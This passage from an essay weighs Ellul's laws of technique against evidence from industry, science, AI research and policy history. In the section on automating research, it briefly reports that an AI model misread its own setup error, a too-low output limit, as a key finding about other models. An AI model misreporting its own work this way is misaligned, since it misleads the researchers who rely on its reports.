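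No one planned the sequence, so Cleveland fits Ellul's description well. But the firms learned from furnaces they were building anyway to make more iron, not from a research program. Allen concluded that the pace of invention depended on the pace of investment, so if firms had stopped building, most of the experiments would have stopped too.

Alessandro Nuvolari found collective invention in the history of the steam engine. Cornwall's mines needed engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive there because it came by sea. In 1811 a group of mine managers had Joel Lean, a respected mine captain, begin publishing monthly reports on how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Engineers could compare designs and copy the best, and they patented little. The engines' average performance roughly tripled by the 1840s.

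The Cornish improvements came from many engineers, but they weren't anonymous. The reports named the engineers, and a good result could win them more work. Individual engineers also made a difference. Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf introduced high-pressure designs that others spent decades refining. The managers steered the work toward fuel economy by choosing to publish figures for it. Engine owners in coal-mining districts, where fuel was cheap, had much less reason to care about fuel economy.

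### The learning curve

Costs often fall so regularly that improvement looks automatic. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. In its usual modern form, his formula for the cost of the nth unit is

C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. When the first unit costs 1,000, the second costs 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about 107.

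When costs fall as output grows, the cause may be people's decisions rather than production itself, because other things usually grow along with output. Suppose a firm's research department cuts costs by 20% every two years, and total output happens to double every two years. The data will fit Wright's formula perfectly, even though the workers have learned nothing from making the product. If the firm then closes the department and keeps doubling its output, costs will stop falling. The cause can also run the other way, because a lower price attracts more buyers and so increases output.

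American shipyards during the Second World War are a standard example of learning from experience. They built thousands of cargo vessels called Liberty ships, and the labor needed for each ship fell rapidly. The economist Peter Thompson recovered records of the yards' investment and found that new equipment accounted for a large part of the gain that earlier studies had credited to experience. The steelworks at Horndal in Sweden is better evidence for Ellul, because output per hour there rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years with almost no new investment. Even there, it isn't clear from the figures whether workers were learning, managers were reorganizing the work or everyone was working harder.

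### When a scientist or inventor dies

If anyone with the right training can do the job, losing one person should make little difference. Economists have tested this by studying unexpected deaths, because these usually have nothing to do with how well the work was going.

In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. After the deaths, the collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied American patent holders, most of whom were not eminent. Eight years after an inventor's early death, surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, and produced about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

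Colleagues evidently couldn't hire an equivalent replacement, even for a fairly ordinary inventor. Ellul could answer that other teams might have made the missing inventions, so technique as a whole may have lost nothing. A later study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen partly supports him. After a star scientist died, collaborators published much less in the star's field, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

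However, the outsiders drew on different earlier research. They seem to have stayed out of the field while the star was alive and then taken it in a different direction. So a prominent scientist may be replaceable in that work continues at a similar pace without them, yet still strongly influence which work people do.

### Progress in language models

Researchers have recently tried to divide the progress of AI language models into large and small steps. They measure a training method's efficiency by how much computation it needs to reach a given level of performance. By one earlier estimate, better methods cut this amount by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the changes responsible.

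They first trained small models, changing one component at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than two. Together, the tested changes made a model 7.9 times as efficient as a 2012-style one, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The small improvements partly duplicated one another, which fits poorly with Ellul's picture of minute gains that can be added indefinitely.

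Gundlach and colleagues then compared methods at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, lets a model relate all the pieces to one another at once. Its advantage grew as models became larger, and so did the gain from correcting how developers divided computation between making a model bigger and training it on more text. The table gives the gains that the researchers extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. Because the gains multiply, each share is calculated from their logarithms.

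| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many small inventions could explain the difference. But even if small inventions explained all of it, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of the logarithmic gain.

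The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a slightly different trend for LSTMs would change the factor considerably. Counting the Transformer as one change also leaves out some of its history. It was a large step, but no single person invented it. Its paper lists eight equal contributors in random order, and they built on attention, a method that other researchers had published in 2014.

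Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reached a seemingly different result. They combined publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their comparison started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it left out the largest step in the other study. They also used small models, which may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text.

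The improvements in text are closer to what Ellul had in mind. Developers collected more web pages, extracted the text more cleanly and filtered out more bad material. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could have found many of these improvements just by testing one selection of text against another. If so, the work needed little individual insight, but people still had to decide what a good model should be able to do, because they judged each selection by the resulting model's performance.

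Smooth progress is weak evidence for a stream of small inventions. In a 2013 review quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace found that improvements in fields such as chess programs and physics simulation tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves. But a single invention can also produce a smooth curve if its advantage grows with scale and firms keep spending more. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers of the same design, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer.

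The usual measure of progress makes this easy to miss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional formula as C = A × T, where C is a model's capability, T is the computation used to train it and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they infer it from the growth in capability that T doesn't explain. If an existing algorithm works better at larger scale, A rises when a company buys more chips, even if nobody has invented anything. As with Wright's curve, an apparently automatic improvement in technique may result from a decision to spend money.

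### Credit for a proof

Mathematicians have had to decide in practice how much an individual contributes when a machine does much of the work. Tara Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026) found that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a result on the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The paper listed only the company as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, reports that another post named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people who worked on the last stage.

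Bubeck's argument resembles Ellul's account of the inventor who puts his name on other people's accumulated work. But OpenAI's model had also learned from mathematicians who never worked there, so a paper signed by the company leaves out contributors too. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a different way of handling credit. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on his personal website as work done with Claude.

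Most publishers don't let anyone list an AI tool as an author, because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,300 people have signed (Leiden University, 2026), also reserves authorship for humans. According to *Quick clarification on authorship*, some mathematicians refused to sign because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. The essay defends the declaration's position as a political one that doesn't follow from the concept of an author. If that is right, the rules for credit don't reliably show who was indispensable.

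In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), the mathematician Qi Guo proposed a rule intended to measure this. It would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would get credit only for what was indispensable, such as choosing the problem or finding a decisive reformulation. A calculation that earned credit one year might earn none the next, much as Ellul expected the individual's role to shrink. But people would still get credit for choosing the problem, which is a decision about direction.

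In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed a conjecture about two classes of problems called VP and VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs of it within hours of each other in November 2026, so neither company was indispensable to the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw the conjecture as a step toward the more famous P versus NP problem, which AI companies seem especially eager to solve. Valiant had supplied the question, and both companies had chosen to use their computing power on problems of this kind.

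## How techniques combine, accumulate and are lost

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which problems to work on, but nobody planned the whole stock of earlier mathematics and computing they used. Ellul's two laws describe how such a stock grows. The first is that technical progress within a civilization is irreversible. The second is that this progress tends to be geometric, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in each period rather than adding the same amount.

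Ellul based the geometric law on his argument that techniques combine. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. Propaganda came from joining techniques of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. The more techniques people have, the more combinations they can make, so he expected discoveries to appear everywhere "almost without deliberate will".

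Ellul compared irreversibility to counting, since one can always add 1 to any number. But even if people can always add a technique, they may still lose others. Ellul allowed two exceptions to his law. A single technique can run into a barrier, though people sometimes get past it, as when aircraft broke the sound barrier. And when a society collapses, some of its methods disappear before a successor can take them over. In explaining why some branches advance faster than others, he also wrote that "certain retrogressions are always possible". His law therefore applies only to technique as a whole, in a society that survives.

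### Counting combinations

With n techniques, people can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each technique is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Subtracting the empty one and the n single techniques leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more techniques.

| Techniques | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

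Going from ten techniques to twenty multiplies the number of possible pairs by about four and the number of combinations of any size by about a thousand. If a fixed share of the pairs produced something useful every year, technique would grow by a larger percentage each year, which is faster than Ellul's geometric law. But income per person in the United States, a rough measure of technical progress, has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, with no lasting acceleration.

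In the economist Martin Weitzman's model, published in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), researchers make new ideas by pairing old ones, and each success can be paired with every earlier idea. Developing a pair into something usable costs money, and the chance of success depends on how much researchers spend. A society with few ideas may run short of pairs to try, but as ideas accumulate, it has far more pairs than it can afford to develop. Growth then depends on how much of its income it spends on trying them.

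A laboratory that tested one combination a day would need just over six months to test all 190 pairs of twenty techniques, and about 2,870 years to test all 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. At the same pace, adding a twenty-first technique would double the time for all combinations to about 5,740 years.

Weitzman's result is a problem for the phrase "almost without deliberate will". If researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations, people choose which ones to test and fund the work. Most combinations, such as a garbage-disposal unit with a telegraph, aren't worth testing, and a good engineer saves a lot of work by seeing this beforehand. Ellul could reply that engineers with the same training will choose the same combinations. The evidence on independent invention supports him where many people already want to solve a problem, but not in general.

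### The growth equation

Economists often describe how research effort and existing knowledge produce new knowledge with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = θ·L·A^φ

Here A is the stock of techniques, or a measure of how well they work, and dA/dt is the amount added per year. L is the amount of research labor, and the constant θ (theta) is its productivity. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the existing stock affects further discovery. If φ is positive, earlier techniques help researchers find new ones, as Ellul assumed. If φ is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel out.

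Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ·L·A^(φ−1). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate rises if φ is above 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and falls if φ is below 1. When φ is 0, researchers add the same amount every year, which is the arithmetic progression that Ellul ruled out.

Ellul's geometric law therefore holds only if φ is 1 or the number of researchers keeps growing. He reported that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, which is growth of about 7% a year. Even with φ at 0, that increase alone would eventually make A grow by about 7% a year. Ellul took the doubling as a sign that "technique engenders itself", but universities, firms and governments had to train and pay these people. If they had stopped expanding this workforce, A's percentage growth rate would have fallen.

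Nicholas Bloom, who also led the experiment in the Indian mills, measured this dependence with Charles Jones and two other economists in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They divided spending on chip research by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

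The study's figures also imply that φ was about 0.8 for chips. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. L rose by a factor of 18 over the same period, so A^(1−φ) must have risen by the same factor for the growth rate to stay constant. Earlier chips helped engineers design later ones, but not enough to maintain the pace without more engineers. For the American economy as a whole, the study's estimates imply a φ of about −2.

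### When AI does the research

If AI systems do research, better techniques also increase the amount of research labor. Suppose A measures how capable AI is, and AI supplies labor in proportion to it, so that L = cA for some constant c. The equation becomes

dA/dt = θ·c·A^(1+φ)

and the percentage growth rate is θ·c·A^φ. Growth now speeds up whenever φ is above 0. It continues at a constant percentage if φ is exactly 0 and slows down if φ is below 0, though A keeps rising. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of successive doublings in months if the first one takes a year.

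| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| −2 | 12 | 48 | 192 | 768 |

If φ is 0.8, A becomes infinite after about 28 months, so the equation must become inaccurate before then. This is still the nearest economic equivalent of self-augmentation, because growth can continue without anyone hiring more researchers.

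The equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the growth equation includes these exponents and compute stays fixed, the exponent on A falls from 1 + φ to 0.55 + φ. Growth then speeds up only if φ is above 0.45. AI may make combinations very easy to propose, but a company still has to buy the chips to test them and decide which tests to run.

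### How much AI speeds up AI research

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models it tested in November 2026 met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Reusing ideas is no great handicap if technique grows by combination, but relying on first attempts is more serious because most combinations fail.

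In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text the tested models could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

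AI nevertheless seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

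Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and counting that increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, more of the acceleration came from Anthropic's decision about where to use its chips.

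The gap between research labor and results is large on either account. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must multiply research labor by about ten to double the overall pace, because researchers also need compute for experiments and faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Even if all these numbers are right, most of the additional labor goes into keeping up with harder problems and waiting for experiments.

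The newest measured speed-up comes from a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than employees' impressions. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also measures a program's running time, which is unusually easy to check.

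None of this establishes the value of φ for AI research. The pace of research could double as AI takes over much of the work, then level off if the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than AI improves. It could also keep rising, as Cotra fears.

### Tasmania

Ellul claimed that all of history supported his law of irreversibility, so a small society without machines is a fair test of it. Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded, with no bone tools, fitted clothing or fishing gear. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish until roughly 3,500 years ago. Both practices ended even though their society had not collapsed.

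In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the island's population, perhaps 4,000 people, was too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and now and then a learner does better than the teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

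Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people learning from one another. A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the teacher. Below a population of e^(α/β − 0.577), skill declines. If a skill is fairly easy to copy, with α/β equal to 7, about 620 people can maintain it. If α/β is 9, it takes about 4,550, so 4,000 people would gradually lose it without ever deciding to give it up.

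The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived. The archaeologist Harry Allen had already suggested that they stopped eating fish because fattier foods such as seal were a better use of their time. If so, they dropped a method that was no longer worth the effort, and Ellul would be unlikely to count that as a retreat. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that models like Henrich's link population to complex culture only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic record contradicts the models' predictions.

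Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the mechanism in 2013 with a computer game. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 learned to design a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups preserved the designs better and improved them more often. This makes it plausible that small groups lose techniques involuntarily, but a game lasting a few hours can't establish why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools thousands of years ago.

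### Designing nuclear weapons

Even in a country of millions, only a few hundred people may practice a particular skill. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied one such group, nuclear weapons designers, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), interviewing about fifty people from the American weapons laboratories. The designers explained that their computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, so they also needed judgment, which they had developed by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. Such judgment is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down.

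The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nuclear weapon designers stopped working and didn't train successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the skill. They didn't expect the bomb to disappear, because later designers would know it was possible and would have the published physics and faster computers.

Earlier bomb programs give some support to this argument. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years from August 1945 to test its own. Britain decided to build one in January 1947 and needed more than five years to test it, though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries also had to build plants to produce plutonium, so the delays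 don't reflect tacit knowledge alone.

A clearer example comes from the 2000s, when American engineers needed to make more of a classified material called Fogbank for aging warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew had left. The new material did not work properly at first. Engineers eventually found that modern purification was removing an impurity that the original had contained. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance.

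The government recovered the method after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in extra spending. This supports Ellul insofar as a rich state can usually regain a technique it wants. But the case also shows that a technique can disappear within a generation, even in the richest country in the world, if nobody practices it.

### Supersonic passenger flight

The American supersonic airliner differs from these cases because Congress gave it up on purpose. President Kennedy announced the program in 1963, and the government chose Boeing's design at the end of 1966. The main objections were the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration exposed Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months, and by the end 27% of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Airlines had reserved more than a hundred of Boeing's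 planes, but in March 1971 both houses of Congress voted against further funding, and Boeing never finished a prototype.

Ellul conceded that this was a real renunciation, though he could have tried to explain it as a choice of the more efficient method. Concorde, which Britain and France built, crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours with around 100 passengers. It burned roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many. The choice between them was a trade-off between speed and fuel, and Concorde was better only for people who valued their time highly enough. Congress also had to decide how much weight to give the people on the ground, who would hear the sonic booms whether or not they ever flew.

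The technique survived the decision. Air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft, and Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003. Ellul's law applies only to technique as a whole, so the end of one kind of airliner can't refute it. The decision does count against his idea of automatism, because legislators stopped a project that engineers wanted to finish, and the country didn't reverse it despite pressure from a foreign rival that was already flying.

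The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973, and the ban lasted more than fifty years. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and in June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. As of December 2026, no airline offers supersonic flights, and crossing the Atlantic takes about twice as long as it did on Concorde in 1977.

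## Technical answers to problems that technique creates

Ellul thought techniques multiply partly because people can combine them, and partly because each one causes problems that people try to solve with another. People can't ignore the harm a technique causes, and only a technical response seems to work, but that response then causes harm of its own.

In his example of garbage-disposal units, food waste polluted the rivers and engineers had to put oxygen back into the water. But New York City used a simpler answer in the 1970s. It banned disposal units wherever its sewers could overflow into the rivers, and residents put their food scraps in the garbage can. The city lifted the ban in 1997, after a trial of almost two years found that the units would do little harm.

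A technique can be much harder to stop using once people depend on it. Ellul argued in 1977 that farmers who have used pesticides can't go back, because the insects have adapted and would be worse than before. Farmers who plant high-yield rice or wheat have to keep buying the chemical fertilizer it needs. Ellul added that people are not free to put off solving such problems, but often they are. Congress, for example, put off regulating steamboat boilers for fifteen years while passengers died.

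### How the problems add up

Suppose a technique creates a problem of size 1, and solving it creates new problems whose total size is r. Solving those creates problems of size r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total, including the original problem, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

| r | Problem left after ten rounds | Total so far | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2 |
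| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 18.5 | no limit |

At r = 0.9, each round is easier than the one before, but people eventually deal with ten times the original problem in total, so engineers might reasonably feel that they are getting nowhere. The process continues forever at full strength only if r is at least 1, so examples of technical solutions with side effects aren't enough to prove Ellul right. He also has to show that the side effects are at least as large as the problems they replaced, and that people had no other kind of answer.

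Ellul claimed that r is above 1, though not in those terms. In *The Technological Bluff*, published in French in 1988, he wrote that technical progress "raises more and greater problems than it solves" at each stage. But a few pages earlier he had conceded that the gains and losses differ in kind and can't be compared, let alone quantified. Without a common measure, nobody can say that the new problems are greater.

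One of his main examples was overpopulation, which he attributed to vaccines, hygiene and other techniques that keep people alive. He reported a general view that the world would have to triple its food production within twenty-five years. The grain harvest grew by only about 60% in that time, but the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from about 23% in the early 1990s to 13% in the mid-2010s. Population growth also slowed as incomes rose, more girls went to school and contraception spread. Vaccines did help create a new problem, but it was smaller than he expected, and people dealt with it partly by means that were not technical in any ordinary sense.

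### The case for technological fixes

The American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw technical answers to social problems as an opportunity. According to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018), he coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. A technological fix is a device that removes or reduces a problem without changing people's behavior or institutions.

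Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to act differently. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. For example, a woman has to remember a contraceptive pill every day, but she has to agree to an intrauterine device only once. Building cars that protect drunk drivers in a crash is easier than persuading everyone to drive sober. Weinberg also credited the hydrogen bomb with keeping the peace, since it made large-scale war too frightening for leaders to start.

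Weinberg admitted that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. The peace kept by the bomb was fragile, so he proposed civil defense to stabilize it, and nuclear-powered desalination plants to reduce conflict between rich and poor countries. This is very close to Ellul's loop, except that Weinberg approved of it. He thought technology would never replace social reform but could allow more time for it.

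Weinberg's position also illustrates why people may choose a technical answer even when others exist. He pointed out that the government already had large laboratories full of engineers, and he urged it to use them on social problems. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available as a solution. Ellul noticed that road builders likewise keep building after the network is adequate because they already have the staff and machines.

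Weinberg thought that persuading people to use less water was too slow and uncertain, and expected desalination plants to supply dry coasts within ten or twenty years. Los Angeles has since cut its water use below the 1970 level, although it has about a million more people. The city charged heavy users more, restricted lawn watering, and promoted efficient toilets and showerheads. Car safety also needed both devices and rules. American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but only about 14% of people wore them in the early 1980s. States then began to require people to wear them, and about 90% now do.

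In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for predicting when a technological fix will work, which Hill sets out in *Three rules for technological fixes*. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing standardized technical core.

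They contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine works much the same in any clinic, even in a badly run health system. Its benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving it for two centuries. Teaching depends on the teacher, the child and the school. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports their view that no method of teaching reading has dominated for long or clearly improved, even over a century. If that is right, Ellul was wrong to expect education to improve steadily as thousands of teachers refined their methods.

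The eradication of smallpox shows how little trouble a good technical fix can leave behind. After the last natural case in 1977, countries stopped vaccinating the public because it was no longer necessary. Some danger remained because laboratories kept the virus. A woman in Birmingham, England, died after a laboratory outbreak in 1978. But this danger is tiny compared with that of the disease, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

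The three rules are less reliable for deciding where to spend money. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson favored research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-emission energy. Since then, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 90%, while capturing carbon dioxide from the air still removes only a tiny fraction of emissions. The rules also don't predict side effects. CFC refrigerants met all three rules and solved the problem of poisonous leaks from refrigerators, but they damaged the ozone layer.

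### Resistant insects and extra driving

The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton seeds, is a good test of Ellul's claim about pesticides, because American and Indian farmers both planted Bt cotton against it, with very different results. Bt cotton contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the caterpillar. Insects can evolve resistance to the protein just as they do to sprays.

American regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton as well. Insects without resistance survived there and mated with any resistant ones, which slowed the spread of resistance. From 2006, a program in Arizona also released billions of sterile moths. The insect disappeared from the state, and in 2021 Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reported that this had helped farmers cut their use of insecticides against all cotton pests by 82%.

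Few Indian farmers planted ordinary cotton for this purpose, and by the mid-2010s the caterpillar could survive even cotton with two Bt proteins. K. R. Kranthi and Glenn Stone found that by 2018 farmers were spending 37% more per hectare on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived. Part of that money went on controlling other insects that Bt does not kill, and spending is only a rough measure of harm. Still, the contrast suggests that r can depend on whether somebody makes and enforces a rule about how to use a technique, and not only on the technique itself.

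Some fixes lose part of their benefit because people respond to them, which economists call the rebound effect. A car that uses less fuel is cheaper to drive, so its owner may drive more. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender studied American driving from 1966 to 2001 and estimated that extra driving eventually used up about 22% of the fuel that better efficiency would have saved. For 1997 to 2001, when incomes were higher and fuel was cheaper, their estimate was about 11%. If every fix left a new problem 22% as large as the one it addressed, and each new problem were fixed in turn, the problems would eventually add up to only 1.28 times the original.

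A rebound can also exceed the saving. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler studied a Mexican program that helped households replace old appliances. They found that new refrigerators saved about a quarter of the electricity that planners had predicted. Households with new air conditioners used more electricity than before, so r for their electricity use was above 1. But these households probably also had cooler homes, so counting all of their extra consumption as a new problem is misleading.

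### Bans, prices and substitutes

Indonesia is a direct counterexample to Ellul's claim that pesticide users can't go back. By the mid-1980s, insecticides had killed the spiders and other predators that ate the brown planthopper, and the planthopper was destroying rice crops. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides on rice, then phased out subsidies that had covered most of the cost of pesticides. It also trained farmers to monitor their fields. Within a few years, farmers were using less than half as much pesticide, and the rice harvest had continued to grow.

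Leaded gasoline took longer to eliminate, but its history also suggests that r was well below 1. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. The lead then poisoned people who breathed the exhaust. The United States began to restrict it in the 1970s, let refineries trade their shrinking lead allowances in the 1980s, and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Average blood lead levels in young children fell by about 95% between the late 1970s and the 2010s. One substitute, the chemical MTBE, leaked from storage tanks and polluted groundwater. Many states therefore banned it too, and refineries turned to ethanol. The polluted wells were a smaller problem than nationwide lead poisoning.

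Refrigerants went through even more rounds. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs as a safe replacement in 1928. CFCs turned out to destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Many manufacturers switched to HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Over a century, a kilogram of the common refrigerant HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,300 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, compared with about 10,200 times for the CFC it replaced. Counting only warming, r is about 0.13. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce HFCs as well. Some of the newest substitutes break down into a very persistent acid whose effects scientists still dispute.

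Such a substitute supports Ellul's claim that technique grows, because chemists had to invent new chemicals so that people could keep their refrigerators. He could also point out that hardly anyone considered giving up refrigeration. But the substitute doesn't show that people had no choice. Governments agreed to limit CFCs before manufacturers had good replacements for many uses, and the limits gave companies a reason to develop them. Some firms replaced spray cans with pumps and roll-ons. A substitute would be strong evidence for Ellul if people couldn't give up or restrict the original technique, and if the substitute did at least as much harm.

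Ellul could also have replied that the rules themselves are technique. His definition includes organization, and in 1977 he described the administration needed to coordinate the scrapping of old cars as "a second technological level". He also wrote in 1954 that he would expect an improvement in technique to follow when people abandon a technique because of its bad effects. On this view, the Montreal Protocol, Indonesia's ban and New York's rule about kitchen sinks could all count as technical responses.

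Some of this is reasonable, since a treaty needs inspectors, reports and measurements, which cost money and can cause problems of their own. But if every effective response is technique, it is true by definition that only technique can solve the problems of technique. The claim then no longer implies that people are trapped, since banning something would count as technique too. It also doesn't support the idea that nobody decides, because governments debated these rules and could have rejected them.

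### Software flaws that AI finds

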